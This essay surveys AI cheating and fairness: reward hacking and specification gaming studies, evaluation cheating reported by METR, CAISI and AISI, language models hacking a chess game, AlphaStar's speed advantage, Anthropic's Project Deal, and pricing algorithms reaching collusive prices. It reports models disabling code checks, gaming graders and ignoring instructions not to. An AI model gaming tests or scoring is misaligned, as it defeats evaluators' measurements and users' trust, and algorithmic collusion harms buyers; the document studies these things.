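A program can also cheat without deceiving anybody. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, describes in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) how OpenAI's model o3 got impossibly high scores on some programming tasks by subverting the scoring. o3 generally explained in its visible output what it was doing.

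### Following the letter of a task

Such behaviour is a form of specification gaming, which means satisfying the literal statement of a goal while defeating what its author intended. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, give the example of a simulated robot arm that was supposed to put a red block on top of a blue one. Its designers rewarded it for raising the bottom face of the red block, so it turned the block upside down. Krakovna and colleagues blame the specification, not the learning algorithm, because the algorithm did what the reward encouraged.

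Krakovna and colleagues contrast this solution with Move 37, an unexpected move that helped the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Both solutions surprised people, but only Move 37 was welcome. They place the two on a spectrum and admit that they have no objective way to distinguish the two kinds.

Hill's *Gaming the System* defines gaming a system as finding a result that its rules accept but its designers don't want. Hill suspects that no amount of refinement can make the results the rules accept match the results the designers want. She leaves games such as chess out of her definition because players make visible moves in full mutual understanding. That explains why Move 37 was legitimate, since Go players want only that a move be legal and good. But games can have loopholes too. Reddy Mack broke no written rule when he obstructed the Brooklyn catcher in 1887, and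 the umpire still ruled against his team.

Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, measured how often language models do this in eight settings. In one, a model handles customer complaints and must send every customer a link for rating its service. The researchers compared how often it left out the link for angry and friendly customers. A model that simply forgot would leave it out equally often for both, so leaving it out more often for angry customers indicates that the model is protecting its rating. In another setting, a model can meet its sales quota only by recording an invalid sale.

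All the leading models they tested gamed the specification at least sometimes in most settings, xAI's Grok 4 most often and Anthropic's Claude models least. They also compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. The rate of gaming rose by 32 to 170 per cent. The rise averaged 301 per cent on coding tasks and 43 per cent on others, perhaps because much of the training was in coding. Some of the increase may reflect greater ability, since the earlier models sometimes couldn't get far enough in a task to exploit it.

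### Cheating as a spoiled measurement

People who test AI systems have a practical reason to set aside the model's intentions. Hamin and Edelman wrote *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* for CAISI, the AI centre at the American standards institute NIST. They say a model cheats on an evaluation when it invalidates the measurement by exploiting a gap between what the task is meant to measure and how the task actually works. In NIST's *Background* to the findings, CAISI explains that what matters for measurement is whether the solution violates the evaluator's intent, whatever the model understood.

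The paper divides cheating into solution contamination, in which a model gets information that gives away the answer, and grader gaming, in which it satisfies the automatic scoring without doing the intended task. The table gives the share of test runs in which a model succeeded by cheating.

| Test | What models did | Category | Share of runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | Found answers online | Solution contamination | 0.3% |
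| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | Looked up later versions of the code | Solution contamination | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks in the code | Grader gaming | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (known security flaws) | Crashed the server without using the intended flaw | Grader gaming | 4.8% |

These figures are lower bounds because AI reviewers searched the records and may have missed some cases (CAISI, *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale*, 2025). People then checked each success the reviewers found. Failed attempts were much more common. On Cybench, all 14 models in one comparison tried to guess an answer at least once, and none ever succeeded. CAISI counts these guesses as unsuccessful cheating, although teachers rarely consider it cheating when a student guesses.

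This definition resembles MacRae's account of cheating as unearned victory, without his requirement that the violation be morally wrong. A student who innocently finds the answers printed on the back of an exam paper has spoiled the exam, and the examiner is right to disregard her mark, but she isn't dishonest. Evaluators can use the definition to decide which scores to distrust, but it doesn't justify blaming anyone.

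Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a definition closer to rule-breaking. In its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a model cheats if it takes a shortcut that is outside the task's scope or that the rules forbid, and the label doesn't necessarily imply an intent to deceive. The Decoder reports that five recent models attempted to cheat in 7.8 to 14.1 per cent of runs in AISI's cybersecurity tests, with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview the lowest and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 the highest. AISI counted attempts and CAISI counted successes, so AISI's higher rates don't mean that newer models cheat more.

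### Did the chess programs know what game they were playing?

In early 2025, Palisade Research had language models play chess against Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs. *Sore loser* (Morris, 2025) reports that the researchers told the models to try to win, gave them the black pieces and let them enter moves through a command line. The models could also write down their reasoning, according to Popular Science's *AI tries to cheat at chess when it’s losing*. Seven models took part, according to a TIME report in the AI Incident Database.

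López reports in *A Pair of AI Models Purportedly Acquired Consciousness and Cheated at Chess* that, over hundreds of chess games, OpenAI's o1-preview tried to win outside the rules 37 per cent of the time and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 did so 11 per cent. Only o1-preview succeeded, in 6 per cent of games. Older models such as GPT-4o tried only after the researchers prompted them to.

A defender of the models could argue that they reasonably took the task for a puzzle with no restriction on methods, since they had to beat a far stronger opponent and had a command line to do it with. In that case, they weren't playing chess, so they weren't cheating at it. METR raises a similar possibility about its own tasks, especially those in cybersecurity that already require hacking.

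If the objection is right, a model should behave differently once someone tells it what is wanted. METR tested this with o3 on one programming task. Telling o3 not to cheat, or to solve the task as intended, made almost no difference, and it still planned to game the scoring in most of the 20 runs with each instruction. When the prompt said that the work would help scientists with real research, o3 planned to game the scoring in 14 of 20 runs. By the definition of belief from the war game, an agent that believes its method is allowed would act differently if it knew that the method was forbidden, as the umpire would have changed his call had he known that the ball was out. The instructions forbade the method and o3 mostly used it anyway, so by that definition it did not believe that the method was allowed.

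METR also asked o3 whether one of its plans matched the user's intention, and it answered "no" all ten times. But on some other tasks, it reliably said that its conduct was what the user wanted. AISI found that models described their attempts as wrong less than half the time when asked, possibly because they had misunderstood the rules. Such answers are weak evidence either way, since a model can recognise a breach when asked about it without having considered it while acting.

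Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that telling models not to exploit a particular feature of a task substantially reduced the behaviour but didn't eliminate it. The objection therefore explains some cases but not others. The 37 per cent rate in chess doesn't show by itself whether the objection applies there. It would have to be compared with the rate in games where the instructions clearly allowed only legal moves.

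### How the definition changes the score

Evaluators face these questions even when they only report numbers. METR summarises a model's ability by its time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. It measures a task's length by how long the task takes a skilled person. In June 2026 it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected cheating at a higher rate than for any public model it had evaluated with the same basic set-up. The model's measured time horizon depended mainly on how METR scored the attempts in which it detected cheating (METR, 2026).

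| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest, although all three come from the same runs of the same model. METR considers none of them a robust measurement. Its tasks can't reliably measure horizons as long as 270 hours, and discarding the attempts left it without data for several of the most informative long tasks.

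The three ways of scoring attempts that use an exploit resemble views about sport. Counting them as failures follows Suits, who held that a cheat can't win. Counting them as successes treats the exploit as a fair way to win, and discarding them is like declaring a match void. METR normally counts them as failures, which makes sense for a user who wants to know what work she can give the model. But this may understate what the model can do, because it might also have solved the task without the exploit.

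### Does permission make an exploit legitimate?

In its published instructions for Claude, Anthropic describes deception as an attempt to create false beliefs that people haven't consented to and wouldn't consent to if they understood what was happening. Claude may play a role, or even lie to a user who asks it to, without being dishonest. By the same standard, a bluff in Diplomacy wouldn't be deceptive if the other players knew what they had agreed to.

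Anthropic is similarly permissive about flawed training tasks. It tells Claude that exploiting a flaw in one is generally acceptable unless Claude is told not to, but that Claude should remember that training can be hard to distinguish from real use. One reason is an Anthropic experiment in which, according to The Decoder, models showed the least malicious behaviour elsewhere when their prompts encouraged such exploits, and the most when their prompts warned against them. The proposed explanation is that a model that treats the exploit as allowed doesn't generalise from cheating to lying and sabotage. CyberScoop reports that Anthropic said its future training would not treat such exploits as strictly unethical.

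This permission may make an exploit harmless to the developer, who gave it and bears the consequences, but the score still doesn't measure what the evaluator wanted to know. A developer also can't give permission on behalf of outsiders. In July 2026, many OpenAI test agents acted together against an outside company, which had not agreed to be part of any test. Similarly, the owners of the two sellers could permit their own programs, and perhaps each other's, to hold the price at $3, but the buyers who pay the extra $50 haven't agreed to it.

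## When is a contest fair if the competitors have unequal machines?

A competitor can have an unfair advantage without breaking any rule. Canaan, Salge and colleagues write in *Leveling the Playing Field* (2019) that people in sport and gaming commonly call a competition unfair if one side benefits substantially from circumstances that should not affect the game. The paper's example is a version of chess in which a player's starting pieces depend on how much weight the player can lift. This game would be unfair even if everyone followed its rules, because strength should not matter in chess as it does in weightlifting.

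When a competitor cheats, the usual response is to punish the competitor. An unfair advantage that breaks no rule is a fault in the contest, and only the organisers can correct it. The rules of most games were written for human players, so there was no reason to limit how many commands a player could give in a second. A program that far exceeds human speed therefore breaks no rule. The organisers have to decide whether the game should test that kind of speed.

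### Levelling person and machine

Canaan and colleagues list seven ways a person and a program can be unequal. Input is the information each side gets about the game, and output is the means of acting on it, including reaction speed and precision. Experience is time spent playing. Knowledge is what others have worked out and passed on, such as a book of chess openings, and compute is processing power. The sixth inequality is psychological, since only people get tired or frightened. The seventh is common sense, which mostly favours people. For example, a person new to a video game can guess that coins are worth collecting and fire is worth avoiding.

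OpenAI Five, a program that played the team video game Dota 2 against people in 2018 and 2019, shows how hard it is to equalise even the first two. It could read the remaining health of every visible unit at once, while a person has to click on the units one by one. An article on the website Motherboard called its advantages "basically cheating" and pointed out that tournaments had disqualified people for using programmable mice. OpenAI had set the program's reaction time to 200 milliseconds, comparable to a person's, but the AI researcher Mike Cook noticed it interrupting spells and coordinating attacks in ways that seemed impossible for people.

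In contests between people, organisers usually regulate only input and output. Someone who has memorised more openings or stays calmer under pressure is considered a better player, but the same advantages can seem unfair in a machine. Before IBM's Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, IBM's team prepared for the openings they expected from him, though none of that preparation came up in the match. Kasparov complained that he should have been able to see the machine's earlier games. Compute is even harder to equalise because there is no obvious unit for it. Energy might work, but nobody can separate the energy a person spends on the game from the energy their body needs to stay alive.

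Canaan and colleagues conclude that a completely fair contest between a person and a machine would require an artificial player that was essentially a flesh-and-blood human. An organiser could try giving the person the machine's aids, such as tables of openings and a spare board for trying out moves. At the limit, she would get the program too, and the same algorithm would choose the moves for both sides. The organiser could instead forbid the machine anything that looks like mere calculation, but then no program could play at all.

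A fair contest doesn't require the competitors to be equal in every respect. In AlphaGo's 2016 match, a person placed its stones on the board. A robot arm would not have made the match fairer, because Go doesn't test how well players handle stones.

### How fast may AlphaStar click?

The fairness of a speed advantage is harder to judge in StarCraft II, a war game in which each player builds a base and commands an army in real time, because professionals need both speed and good strategy. In December 2018, DeepMind's program AlphaStar beat the professionals TLO and MaNa five games to none each. DeepMind said the program had played at about human speed, but many viewers disagreed.

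In *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, Korzekwa (2019) examined the recordings and found that AlphaStar was slower than MaNa in their second game. AlphaStar averaged 180 actions per minute to MaNa's 270, and its fastest five seconds ran at a rate of 495 to his 615. But MaNa reached his peak early in the game by switching back and forth between his workers and his main building, which achieved very little, while AlphaStar reached its peak in battle, where every action mattered.

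Korzekwa therefore looked at combat alone. In games between professionals, he found no clear case of a player exceeding 400 to 450 useful actions per minute, and none of the peaks he checked for one winner was above 215. In every game it won against MaNa, AlphaStar had a five-second burst at a rate of nearly 500 or more, with no misplaced clicks. The critics' analysis behind *Did AlphaStar just click faster?* put its bursts at over 1,000. Korzekwa concluded that speed had probably decided the games, though he thought this was harder to prove than the critics did.

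AlphaStar had also seen the whole map at once, except for areas the game normally hides, while people have to move a camera around the map. In January 2019 MaNa played a version that had to use a camera too, and he won. His win doesn't show how much the wider view had helped, because the new version had trained for only half as long and MaNa had found a weakness to exploit.

For its next test, DeepMind kept the camera and set a stricter speed limit with TLO's help. According to DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), the program could take at most 22 actions in any five seconds, or 264 a minute. But a single action could select a unit, choose an ability and pick a target, which the game counts as up to three actions. In theory, the game's counter could still reach 792 a minute, well above what Korzekwa had seen any person manage in combat. Camera movements also counted toward the limit, so AlphaStar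 would rarely have come close to that figure.

Under these limits, AlphaStar ranked above 99.8 per cent of active players on the game's European servers. TLO, a professional player who had helped to set the limits, said that playing it felt "very fair". His verdict isn't independent, but a professional's sense of what a person could do may be a better guide than a count of actions. AlphaStar played anonymously, and only against people who had agreed that they might face it.

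### What organisers do now

Restricting a machine to human senses has since become part of the challenge. In November 2025 Elon Musk announced that Grok, his company xAI's AI model, would take on the best human team at League of Legends, another team video game. Jack J (2025) reports in *LoL* that Grok would be allowed to see the game only through a camera pointed at a monitor, with no better than normal eyesight, and would not be allowed to react or click faster than a person. Lee "Faker" Sang-hyeok, the game's best-known player, also wanted a speed limit. He says in NOWnews' *LOL電競世紀對決！Faker霸氣喊話：人類的直覺AI是無法完全趕上的* that a match against an AI that could dodge every attack instantly would be meaningless, and that judgement and positioning should decide it. The match still had no date by April 2026, according to International Business Times' *Elon Musk's Grok AI vs Faker*.

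A related program called Groktimus did play in public on 1 December 2026, in a three-hour broadcast of the action game Diablo IV (Imperatrice, 2026, *L'IA de Tesla et SpaceX a passé trois heures à jouer*). It worked from video of the screen and controlled a mouse and keyboard, with no access to the game's memory (henry, 2026, *刚刚，马斯克AI拿“FSD”直播打《暗黑4》，自动驾驶变自动代打！*). That removes most of the inequality in input that people objected to in OpenAI Five. But Groktimus was fighting monsters alongside three people, not competing with them, so nobody had much reason to measure its speed. Some viewers also doubted that it was always in control. The broadcast showed which keys the game received, but not whether the model had pressed them.

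Organisers can level the contest more easily when models play only each other. The Decoder's *Eight frontier AI models battle in chess* describes Game Arena, a Google platform where language models compete. Each pair of models plays dozens of matches, and anyone can inspect the software that runs the games and connects the models to them. Outsiders can therefore check that every model gets the same information, but this doesn't make the models equal in computing power.

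The entrants are also all general-purpose models, which are much weaker at chess than the specialised program AlphaZero, according to *Which AI Model Is The Best At Chess?*. If AlphaZero entered, it would win with legal moves but defeat the purpose of the event, because Google wants to compare general models rather than find the best chess player.

### When people get help from programs

The purpose of the contest matters just as much when both players are people and one has a program to help. Using an aimbot, which automatically points a player's gun at opponents, is cheating in an online shooting game because aiming is a large part of what the game tests. Yet many shooting games include a milder form of automatic aiming for people who use a console controller, which is less precise than a mouse. The game's makers supply this help, and opponents know about it.

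Chess players may study at home with engines, which are programs that analyse positions, and play whatever they remember. Consulting an engine during a tournament game is cheating. In correspondence chess, where a player can take days over a move, the international federation allows engines during the game. Online poker sites generally let players study with software between sessions but forbid live advice during a hand.

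The same machine advice can be fair to use in one setting and unfair in another. In the early 1990s IBM's backgammon program TD-Gammon played certain opening rolls differently from the experts of the time. It turned out to be right, and the experts changed their play. A player today can fairly make the program's move from memory, but not after hearing it through an earpiece. A tournament tests what players can remember and work out alone, whereas correspondence chess partly tests how well they use an engine.

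Fairness also depends on what the opponents have accepted. If two friends play online and one secretly uses an engine, he takes advantage of the other's belief that she is playing him, even if they never discussed engines. If both agree to use engines, neither has grounds for complaint.

### Project Deal

It is less clear what help people may use in a market, because people trade to get things they want, not to test their skill. Many hire others to bargain for them. Anthropic tested what happens when AI agents of unequal ability do the bargaining.

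Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market for second-hand goods that the company ran in its San Francisco office in December 2025. Claude interviewed 69 employees, usually for less than ten minutes, about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how they wanted their agents to negotiate. Each employee had $100 to spend. The agents then advertised goods, haggled and closed deals in the company's chat system without consulting the employees.

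Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most advanced model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest, instead. The employees didn't know that the models differed between runs, or which run would count. The run that counted used only Opus. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees then handed over the goods.

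In the mixed runs, people with Opus completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku, the weaker agent. Anthropic also compared 44 items that Opus sold in one mixed run and Haiku sold in the other, and found that Opus got $3.64 more on average. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bicycle when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

The table gives Anthropic's main estimates. The two price estimates use all 782 deals from the four runs and allow for differences between the items, while the other three use only the mixed runs.

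| Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | Estimate | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance that an item sells | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
| Price received as a seller | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price paid as a buyer | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with a deal (scale of 1 to 7) | 0.22 points higher | 0.378 |

The price effects were 12 or 13 per cent of the average price of $20.05. Their p-values are below 0.05, the threshold researchers usually use. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the model made no difference. Anthropic warns that the estimated effects may be too high, because the agents chose whom to deal with and Opus may have found better opportunities.

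The people who did worse showed little sign of noticing. On a scale where 4 means fair to both sides, they rated deals by Opus at 4.05 on average and deals by Haiku at 4.06. Anthropic also asked participants to rank their results from all four runs. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 the Haiku result. That split could easily be chance, but the sample is too small to rule out a modest preference for Opus.

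Telling an agent to bargain hard didn't make up for a weak model. Sellers' agents with this instruction got about $6 more per item, but almost all of that came from their higher asking prices. After adjusting for asking prices, Anthropic found no significant benefit. Buyers' agents told to bargain hard didn't pay less. Anthropic acknowledges some tension with Imas, Lee and Misra (2025), which found that people's instructions did affect how well their agents performed.

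### A better lawyer or a hidden advantage?

People have long bargained with unequal help, and it isn't cheating to have a better lawyer than your opponent or a persuasive estate agent. In Project Deal, the agents worked from prices their owners had given them, and nobody had to accept an offer. Some of Opus's success also came from finding the buyer who would pay most, which is useful work that markets exist to do and which wrongs no rival. When Opus offered a laboratory-grown ruby at $60, several interested agents bid the price up to $65, whereas Haiku asked for $40 and settled for $35.

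But someone who sees a famous advocate across the courtroom can hire a better one or settle, while the employees with Haiku didn't know they were at a disadvantage. Poker players accept the risk of being bluffed, but these employees had accepted only that an agent would bargain for them. People never know exactly how skilled the other side is, and nobody has to disclose that she has taken a course in negotiation, but a person who keeps getting bad deals can usually learn from them. If the losers can't tell that they are losing, they have no reason to look for a better agent, and competition between the makers of agents won't help them.

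The comparison with lawyers also supports the critics in one respect. Clients are often bad judges of legal work, which is partly why most countries license lawyers. Many countries also provide lawyers to defendants who can't afford one. Evidently, societies think unequal representation can do harm even when it breaks no rule.

It is also unclear whether outsiders gain anything, as buyers do when sellers undercut each other. When Opus gets $27 more for a bicycle, the buyer pays $27 more and nobody else benefits. By Anthropic's estimates, if both sides switched from Haiku to Opus, the seller's gain of $2.68 and the buyer's saving of $2.45 would almost cancel out, leaving the price 23 cents higher. Everyone could then be paying for a better agent just to avoid falling behind. Better agents might still create value by arranging more trades, but Project Deal gives no sign of that, since the real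 run, with Opus on every side, produced slightly fewer deals than the average across the four runs.

Using a better agent is therefore not cheating, but the case for allowing it is weaker when the other side can't know about it or get one as good. Telling people which model they face would solve only the first of these problems. How the agent wins also matters. Anthropic warns that agents in less friendly markets may face attempts to make them reveal information or act against their owners' wishes. An agent that tricks another into disclosing the most that its opponent's owner would pay is more like a lawyer who reads the other side's private papers than one who is better at the job.

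## Why do pricing algorithms that learn by trial and error arrive at high prices?

Economists have run experiments with pricing programs that start out knowing nothing about their market and try different prices to find out which are profitable. Most of these experiments use Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that keeps a running estimate of the long-run value of each action in each situation. When two Q-learning sellers compete in a simulated market, they usually end up charging well above the competitive price. Researchers have reproduced this result many times, but they disagree about whether the programs have learned to collude or have failed to learn to compete.

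### How a Q-learning seller works

In the earlier example, two sellers each charge $3 or $2.50. A Q-learning seller that remembers only the last round can be in four situations: both sellers charged $3, both charged $2.50, it undercut its rival, or its rival undercut it. It has two possible prices in each situation, so it keeps a table of eight numbers, called Q-values. Each Q-value estimates the total discounted profit from charging a given price in a given situation and then charging whichever price looks best in each later round.

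Every round, the program finds the row for last round's prices and normally charges the price with the higher Q-value. It then observes its profit and its rival's price, and revises the one Q-value it has just used:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [π + δ × max Q(s′, a′)].

Here s is the situation at the start of the round, a is the price the seller charged, and π is the profit it earned. The new situation is s′, and max Q(s′, a′) is the highest Q-value in the row for s′, where a′ stands for any price the seller could charge next. As before, δ is the discount factor. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, is the weight given to the latest experience.

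Suppose δ is 0.8, α is 0.1, and both sellers charged $3 last round. In this situation the first seller's Q-values are 500 for $3 and 480 for $2.50. It tries $2.50 anyway, its rival stays at $3, and it earns $150. The highest Q-value in the new situation is 375, which is what $75 a round for ever is worth. The new Q-value for undercutting is then

0.9 × 480 + 0.1 × (150 + 0.8 × 375) = 432 + 45 = 477.

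The estimate falls even though undercutting has just earned 50 per cent more than charging $3 would have, because the table has a low value for the situation that follows. If the rival had never reacted to an undercut, and the highest Q-value in the new situation had therefore been 500, the new estimate would have been 487. After three more such rounds, undercutting would have had a higher estimate than charging $3. The formula has no term for cooperation or punishment, so a rival's reactions can affect the estimates only through experience.

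A seller that always charged the price with the highest Q-value would learn nothing about other prices, so the program sometimes picks a price at random. Calvano and colleagues set the probability of a random choice in round t to e^(−βt). With the β they studied most closely, 0.000004, every choice is random at first, 37 per cent are random after 250,000 rounds, and 2 per cent after a million. They treated learning as complete once neither program's preferred price had changed in any situation for 100,000 rounds. Given enough exploration, Q-learning is guaranteed to find the best strategy for a single decision-maker in a stable environment, but not when a rival is learning at the same time.

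### What happened in the simulated market

Calvano and colleagues used a more realistic market, in which the two products differ a little. A seller that charges slightly more than its rival loses some customers but not all of them, and some people buy neither product. Each unit costs 1 to supply, and seller 1 sells

q₁ = e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / [e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1]

units, where p₁ and p₂ are the two prices. The 0.25 reflects how different the products are, and the final 1 represents the option of buying nothing. In this market the competitive price is 1.473 and the monopoly price is 1.925, as den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, calculate. Each seller's profit is 0.223 at the competitive price and 0.338 at the monopoly price, or 51 per cent more. According to the formula, the share of potential buyers who buy something falls from 94 to 73 per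 cent.

Each program could choose among 15 prices between 1.43 and 1.97, which made 225 situations and 3,375 Q-values. Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each combination of α and β. The average profit-gain index, which is 0 under competition and 1 under monopoly, was between 0.70 and 0.90 for every combination. The programs needed between 400,000 and several million rounds to settle. With typical settings the average was 850,000 rounds, or about eight years if the sellers changed prices every five minutes.

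The table shows how the index changed when Calvano and colleagues varied the market.

| Market | Profit-gain index |
| --- | --- |
| Two sellers | 0.85 |
| Three sellers | 0.64 |
| Four sellers | 0.56 |
| Two sellers, 100 possible prices instead of 15 | 0.70 |
| Two sellers, demand varies at random | 0.70 to 0.80 |
| One seller enters and leaves at random | Below 0.60 |
| Two sellers, δ of 0.35 instead of 0.95 | 0.16 |

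The last row is important evidence that the programs were colluding. In theory, a seller that cares little about future profit should compete, because it has no reason to fear a price war. The programs did roughly that, since the gaps between the 15 prices could produce an index of about 0.12 even without collusion. Programs without memory, which can't punish a rival, also made only modest extra profits.

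Klein (2021), in *Autonomous algorithmic collusion*, studied sellers that take turns setting prices. Each seller keeps its price for two rounds and knows its rival's current price when it chooses a new one. With few prices to choose from, Klein's programs could learn to hold a high price. With more prices, they increasingly ended up in cycles, with prices rising and falling unevenly but staying above the competitive level on average. Calvano and colleagues note that committing to a price for two rounds may itself make coordination easier. The model also doesn't describe software that can change a price at any moment.

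### The forced price cut

To find out why neither seller undercut the other, Calvano and colleagues waited until the programs had settled, then forced one to cut its price for a single round. After that, both programs chose their own prices again.

The other seller usually responded by cutting its price too. When both had been charging 1.78, for example, it cut its price by about 13 per cent, to 1.54, whatever the size of the forced cut. The seller that had been forced to cut also kept its price low in the next round, before the price war had shown up in its rival's prices. Both usually returned to their old prices after five to seven rounds. The forced cut reduced the discounted profit of the seller that made it by 3 or 4 per cent on average, and was unprofitable in more than 95 per cent of cases.

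Calvano and colleagues concluded that the programs had learned to punish defection and then forgive it. They gave particular weight to the response to small price cuts, after which both sellers charged even less than the forced price. Punishment would produce this further drop, which would not be expected if prices were simply drifting back to their earlier level.

### Does the reaction deter anyone?

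Den Boer and colleagues object that strategies without a scheme of reward and punishment can produce the same price pattern. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) investigated this by training 1,024 pairs of programs in the same market and then switching off all learning. The average price was about two thirds of the way from the competitive to the monopoly price. If both sellers charge that price, the profit-gain index is about 0.87, which matches the original result.

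The forced price cut had the same effect as before. But when Lopes de Moraes and De Losso forced a seller to raise its price to the monopoly level, its rival cut its own price in 960 of the 1,024 pairs, and then both prices returned to their earlier levels. It would be odd to punish a rival for charging more, so these cuts may not have been punishment. The researchers accept that this doesn't rule out a punishment strategy, because such a strategy may respond to any departure from the usual prices.

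Their second finding is that prices can return to a high level after a disturbance whether or not it was a defection. Once the programs stop learning, last round's prices alone determine the next ones, so every sequence of prices must eventually repeat itself. In 914 pairs, all 225 situations led to the same final price or cycle, so prices would have returned there after any disturbance. Even pairs with random numbers in their tables returned to their earlier prices 70 per cent of the time, though more slowly than trained pairs, which did so 99 per cent of the time. Calvano and colleagues had found a similar pattern in 92 per cent of their sessions, but took it as a sign that the programs were good at restarting cooperation.

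Deterrence depends most on whether defection is profitable. A one-round price cut was unprofitable in 92 per cent of pairs, much as in the original study. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso then calculated the best possible response to each rival's fixed table, which could involve many unusual prices in a row. This response raised a seller's discounted profit by 17.5 per cent on average. In five pairs trained until they met the original study's standard for having settled, the gain was 10.4 per cent. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude that prices stay high because neither program tries the kind of defection that would be profitable.

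This is strong evidence that the forced price cut doesn't prove what it seemed to. It is weaker evidence that such an arrangement would collapse in practice, because a real competitor doesn't know its rival's table, and a rival that was still learning would adapt. The reaction does make the simplest kind of undercutting unprofitable, so it partly meets Harrington's definition of collusion. The strategies in economic theory meet it more fully because they deter every kind of defection.

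### Does learning take too long to matter?

Den Boer and colleagues explain why the learning is so slow by giving each program only two prices, the competitive one and the monopoly one. While a rival chooses mostly at random, rewarding or punishing it is pointless, and the low price is always better. Strategies that sustain the high price become stable only when random choices are rare enough. The most robust of these charges the high price if both sellers charged the same price last round, and the low price otherwise. In the simulations, it became stable after about 12,300 rounds, when fewer than 29 per cent of choices were random.

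By then both programs were usually charging the low price. To discover that they could do better, both had to try the high price in the same round several times, fairly close together. The chance of both picking it at random was 2 per cent per round at that stage, but less than 0.01 per cent after 40,000 rounds. Of the simulations, 41 per cent ended up reaching this strategy, and about 53 per cent reached no equilibrium.

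Discounting makes the delay harder to justify. With a discount factor (δ) of 0.95, $1 a hundred rounds from now is worth less than one cent today, so a seller shouldn't care what it will earn after 850,000 rounds. In the journal version of *Artificial Collusion*, den Boer and colleagues therefore conclude that Q-learning can reach collusive equilibria only on timescales that are irrelevant to the firm's objective. If rounds are very short, δ should be much closer to 1, but Calvano and colleagues found that Q-learning performs worse when δ is extremely close to 1.

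Calvano and colleagues reply that profits begin to rise long before learning is complete, and that in financial markets millions of rounds can fit into a few days. They add that other algorithms revise many estimates at once and may learn faster, and that firms could train their programs in a simulation before using them.

A drawback of training in advance is that the programs learn behaviour specific to the partner they trained with. When Calvano and colleagues paired programs from different sessions, the profit-gain index fell from 0.85 to about 0.20. It recovered most of the way in less than a tenth of the original learning time, but that still meant tens of thousands of rounds at real prices. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also swapped partners, but with learning switched off, and the programs lost 80 per cent of the price increase.

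The objection about time is convincing against Q-learning, at least in shops. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) adds that there is no evidence that Q-learning is widely used to set real prices. But neither point settles what faster algorithms would do.

### Collusion by mistake

Two programs can also charge high prices because neither has discovered that undercutting the other is profitable. Abada, Lambin and Tchakarov titled a 2024 paper *Collusion by mistake*. Calvano and colleagues had already used that phrase for a result by Cooper and others about programs that ignore their rivals when they estimate demand.

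Suppose each program in the two-seller market looks only at its own prices and sales, and both happen to raise and lower their prices together. Each sells 50 units at $2.50 and 50 at $3, so it estimates that price makes no difference to sales and charges $3. In fact, a seller that charged $3 while its rival charged $2.50 would sell nothing. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) reports that simple programs of this kind can systematically arrive at high prices without punishment or threats.

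Q-learning sellers do take account of their rivals' prices, but they can make a similar mistake. If a program has had bad luck with a low price, its Q-value for that price will be too low, and nothing will correct it once exploration ends. According to *Learning to Charge More* (2025), an earlier paper by Abada and Lambin attributed apparently collusive prices to such imperfect exploration. *Learning to Charge More* also proves that high prices can become permanent when experimentation is limited, and gives a minimum probability that this will happen. Den Boer and colleagues summarise *Collusion by mistake* as finding that more sophisticated algorithms defect to competitive prices. If that holds generally, better software could reduce this problem.

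How a program updates its estimates also matters. After a round at $3 each, an ordinary Q-learning seller revises only its estimate for $3. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes let programs also revise their estimates for prices they had not charged, using the profit each would have earned. In the two-seller market, such a program would learn from the same round that $2.50 would have brought in $150. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso report that this change brought prices down to the competitive level among programs that care only about immediate profit. Such programs have no reason to collude, so the result shows that their high prices came from poor learning. The change may not stop programs that care about future profit from colluding. It also requires a seller to know a good deal about demand, so that it can work out what it would have earned at another price.

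Calvano and colleagues argue that mistakes can't be the whole explanation. In their experiments, profits tended to be higher when the programs explored extensively and learned slowly and persistently. About half the sessions with their main settings ended in strategies that were best responses to each other along the usual path of prices. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition*, however, cites work in which Q-learning with enough exploration showed no collusion. Both may be right, because the exploration in Calvano and colleagues' programs eventually stops, and den Boer and colleagues' analysis suggests that high prices are unstable while programs often choose at random.

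Calvano and colleagues expect firms to drop programs that miss easy profit, but a manager sees only the profit her program makes. If both sellers' programs make the same mistake and earn $100 a round instead of $75, neither manager has an obvious reason to replace hers.

### High prices without threats

*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024), by Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, argues that high prices can arise without threats or mistakes, even though a competent seller might be expected to undercut its rival. It concerns no-regret strategies, which over time do at least about as well as the best single fixed price would have done.

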